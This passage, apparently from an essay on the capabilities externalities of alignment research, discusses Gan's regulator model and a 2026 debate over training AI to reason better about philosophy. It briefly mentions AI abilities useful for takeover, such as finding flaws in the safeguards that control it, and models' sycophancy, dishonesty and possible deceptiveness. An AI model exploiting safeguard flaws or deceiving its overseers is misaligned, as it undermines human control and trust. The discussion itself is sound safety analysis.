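| Spillover, and safety research that benefits from growing computing power | 36.18% | 30.28% | 5.90 points |

The difference in the last row is the largest in any version of Gan's model with this limit on customers' losses. Finding out in advance whether there was a spillover would eliminate this difference, while finding out whether safety research was unproductive would not reduce it. So in this model, measuring the spillover is worth more to the regulator than measuring how well safety research works.

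Most of this loss is a missed chance to do more safety research, which is not what people who worry about capabilities externalities usually have in mind. The model includes only one company and represents its rivals only as a deadline, so it leaves out the possibility that rivals use the safety research to build more capable systems. Including this possibility could make the direct harm much larger than 4 percent.

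### Improving AI at philosophy on purpose

Christiano and Gan both model capability gains as a side effect of alignment research. In the 2026 forum debate over accelerating alignment-relevant capabilities, some people want some of those gains. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny argue that safely handing alignment research over to AI would require AI that is better at messy conceptual questions. Wei Dai wants AI with better strategic judgement, which might help people arrange a pause in development.

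A team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, is working on this with Anthropic. Emery Cooper explains that once AI matches human experts at reducing risk, it could do far more of this work than people do, so it matters how early that happens relative to when AI gains dangerous abilities. Much of the work involves questions whose answers can't be checked, such as how to control a system more capable than any person, and current training methods are weakest on such questions. The team combined three tests into a Conceptual Reasoning Index. One of them, which Anthropic describes, has 407 questions about decisions in which a model has to reason about copies of itself or accurate predictions of its own behaviour.

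The post that opened the debate argues against such work on the grounds that alignment and capabilities research share bottlenecks. Its author expects that inventing a new architecture, or a way for models to keep learning after training, would mostly require the same kind of reasoning as alignment research, about questions without clear answers. Faster progress would also leave less time for work that AI can't speed up much, such as campaigning for a pause.

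The main reply is apparently by Caspar Oesterheld, who leads the Redwood team and wrote most of the decision questions. He argues that outsiders add little to general abilities. The post's author had anticipated this argument and finds it hard to believe three claims together: that outsiders can easily improve conceptual reasoning, that this reasoning overlaps with capabilities research, and that companies have already found the easy gains in capabilities.

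Oesterheld believes all three, because he thinks the overlap is only partial and the easy gains lie outside it. While working on the decision questions, his team sometimes saw older Claude models make absurd arithmetical claims, such as that zero is greater than one, but he doesn't remember them making such errors in other mathematical work. A few training examples might teach a model to use its existing mathematical ability when it reasons about decisions, which would improve its philosophy without improving its mathematics.

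He also doubts that philosophy is a good way to teach the creativity that AI research needs. In mathematics or programming, a company can generate an enormous number of attempts, check which ones work, and reward the rare one that contains a new idea. In philosophy, nobody can reliably identify that attempt, so training would often reward mistakes. A company that wanted more creative AI researchers would do better to train on checkable problems.

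This is a strong reason to expect a low B for philosophical training data, but a weaker one for new training methods. Oesterheld agrees that methods usually transfer between subjects, and says that instruction tuning, which trains models to follow instructions, seems to generalize well. He therefore prefers projects such as recording philosophers' discussions for use as training data. Capabilities researchers, who would be the ones using the data, often tell him informally that his philosophy datasets are too far from the tasks their customers care about to help much.

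The argument that outsiders add little applies only to abilities that companies are trying to improve. Oesterheld is more worried about abilities that would help an AI take over but companies mostly neglect, such as finding flaws in the safeguards that control it. Outsiders could make a large difference to these because few others are working on them. The post's author adds that outsiders may also find it easier to advance the best open models, which could be dangerous too.

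They also disagree about how much good the work would do. The post's author thinks a lack of trust in AI will limit its use in alignment research more than a lack of skill will, because people still can't reliably prevent sycophancy and dishonesty. Oesterheld thinks today's models are aligned enough for better skills to be useful, and says Claude Opus 5.5 helps much more with experimental alignment research than Opus 4.1 did. If he is right, the value of the work may justify a larger externality.

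The dispute over shared bottlenecks is easier to test than most claims about B. WX Blog's 2026 post *Define, measure, and improve reasoning qualities* proposes checking whether improving a quality such as consistent judgements of probability also makes models more deceptive. A similar experiment could train one copy of a model on philosophical discussions and another on the same amount of ordinary text, then compare them on conceptual reasoning and AI research tasks. If the first copy did better only at conceptual reasoning, Oesterheld would be right about that dataset. The post also warns that a company could see the method succeed and apply it to AI research, but the experiment would not show how likely that is.
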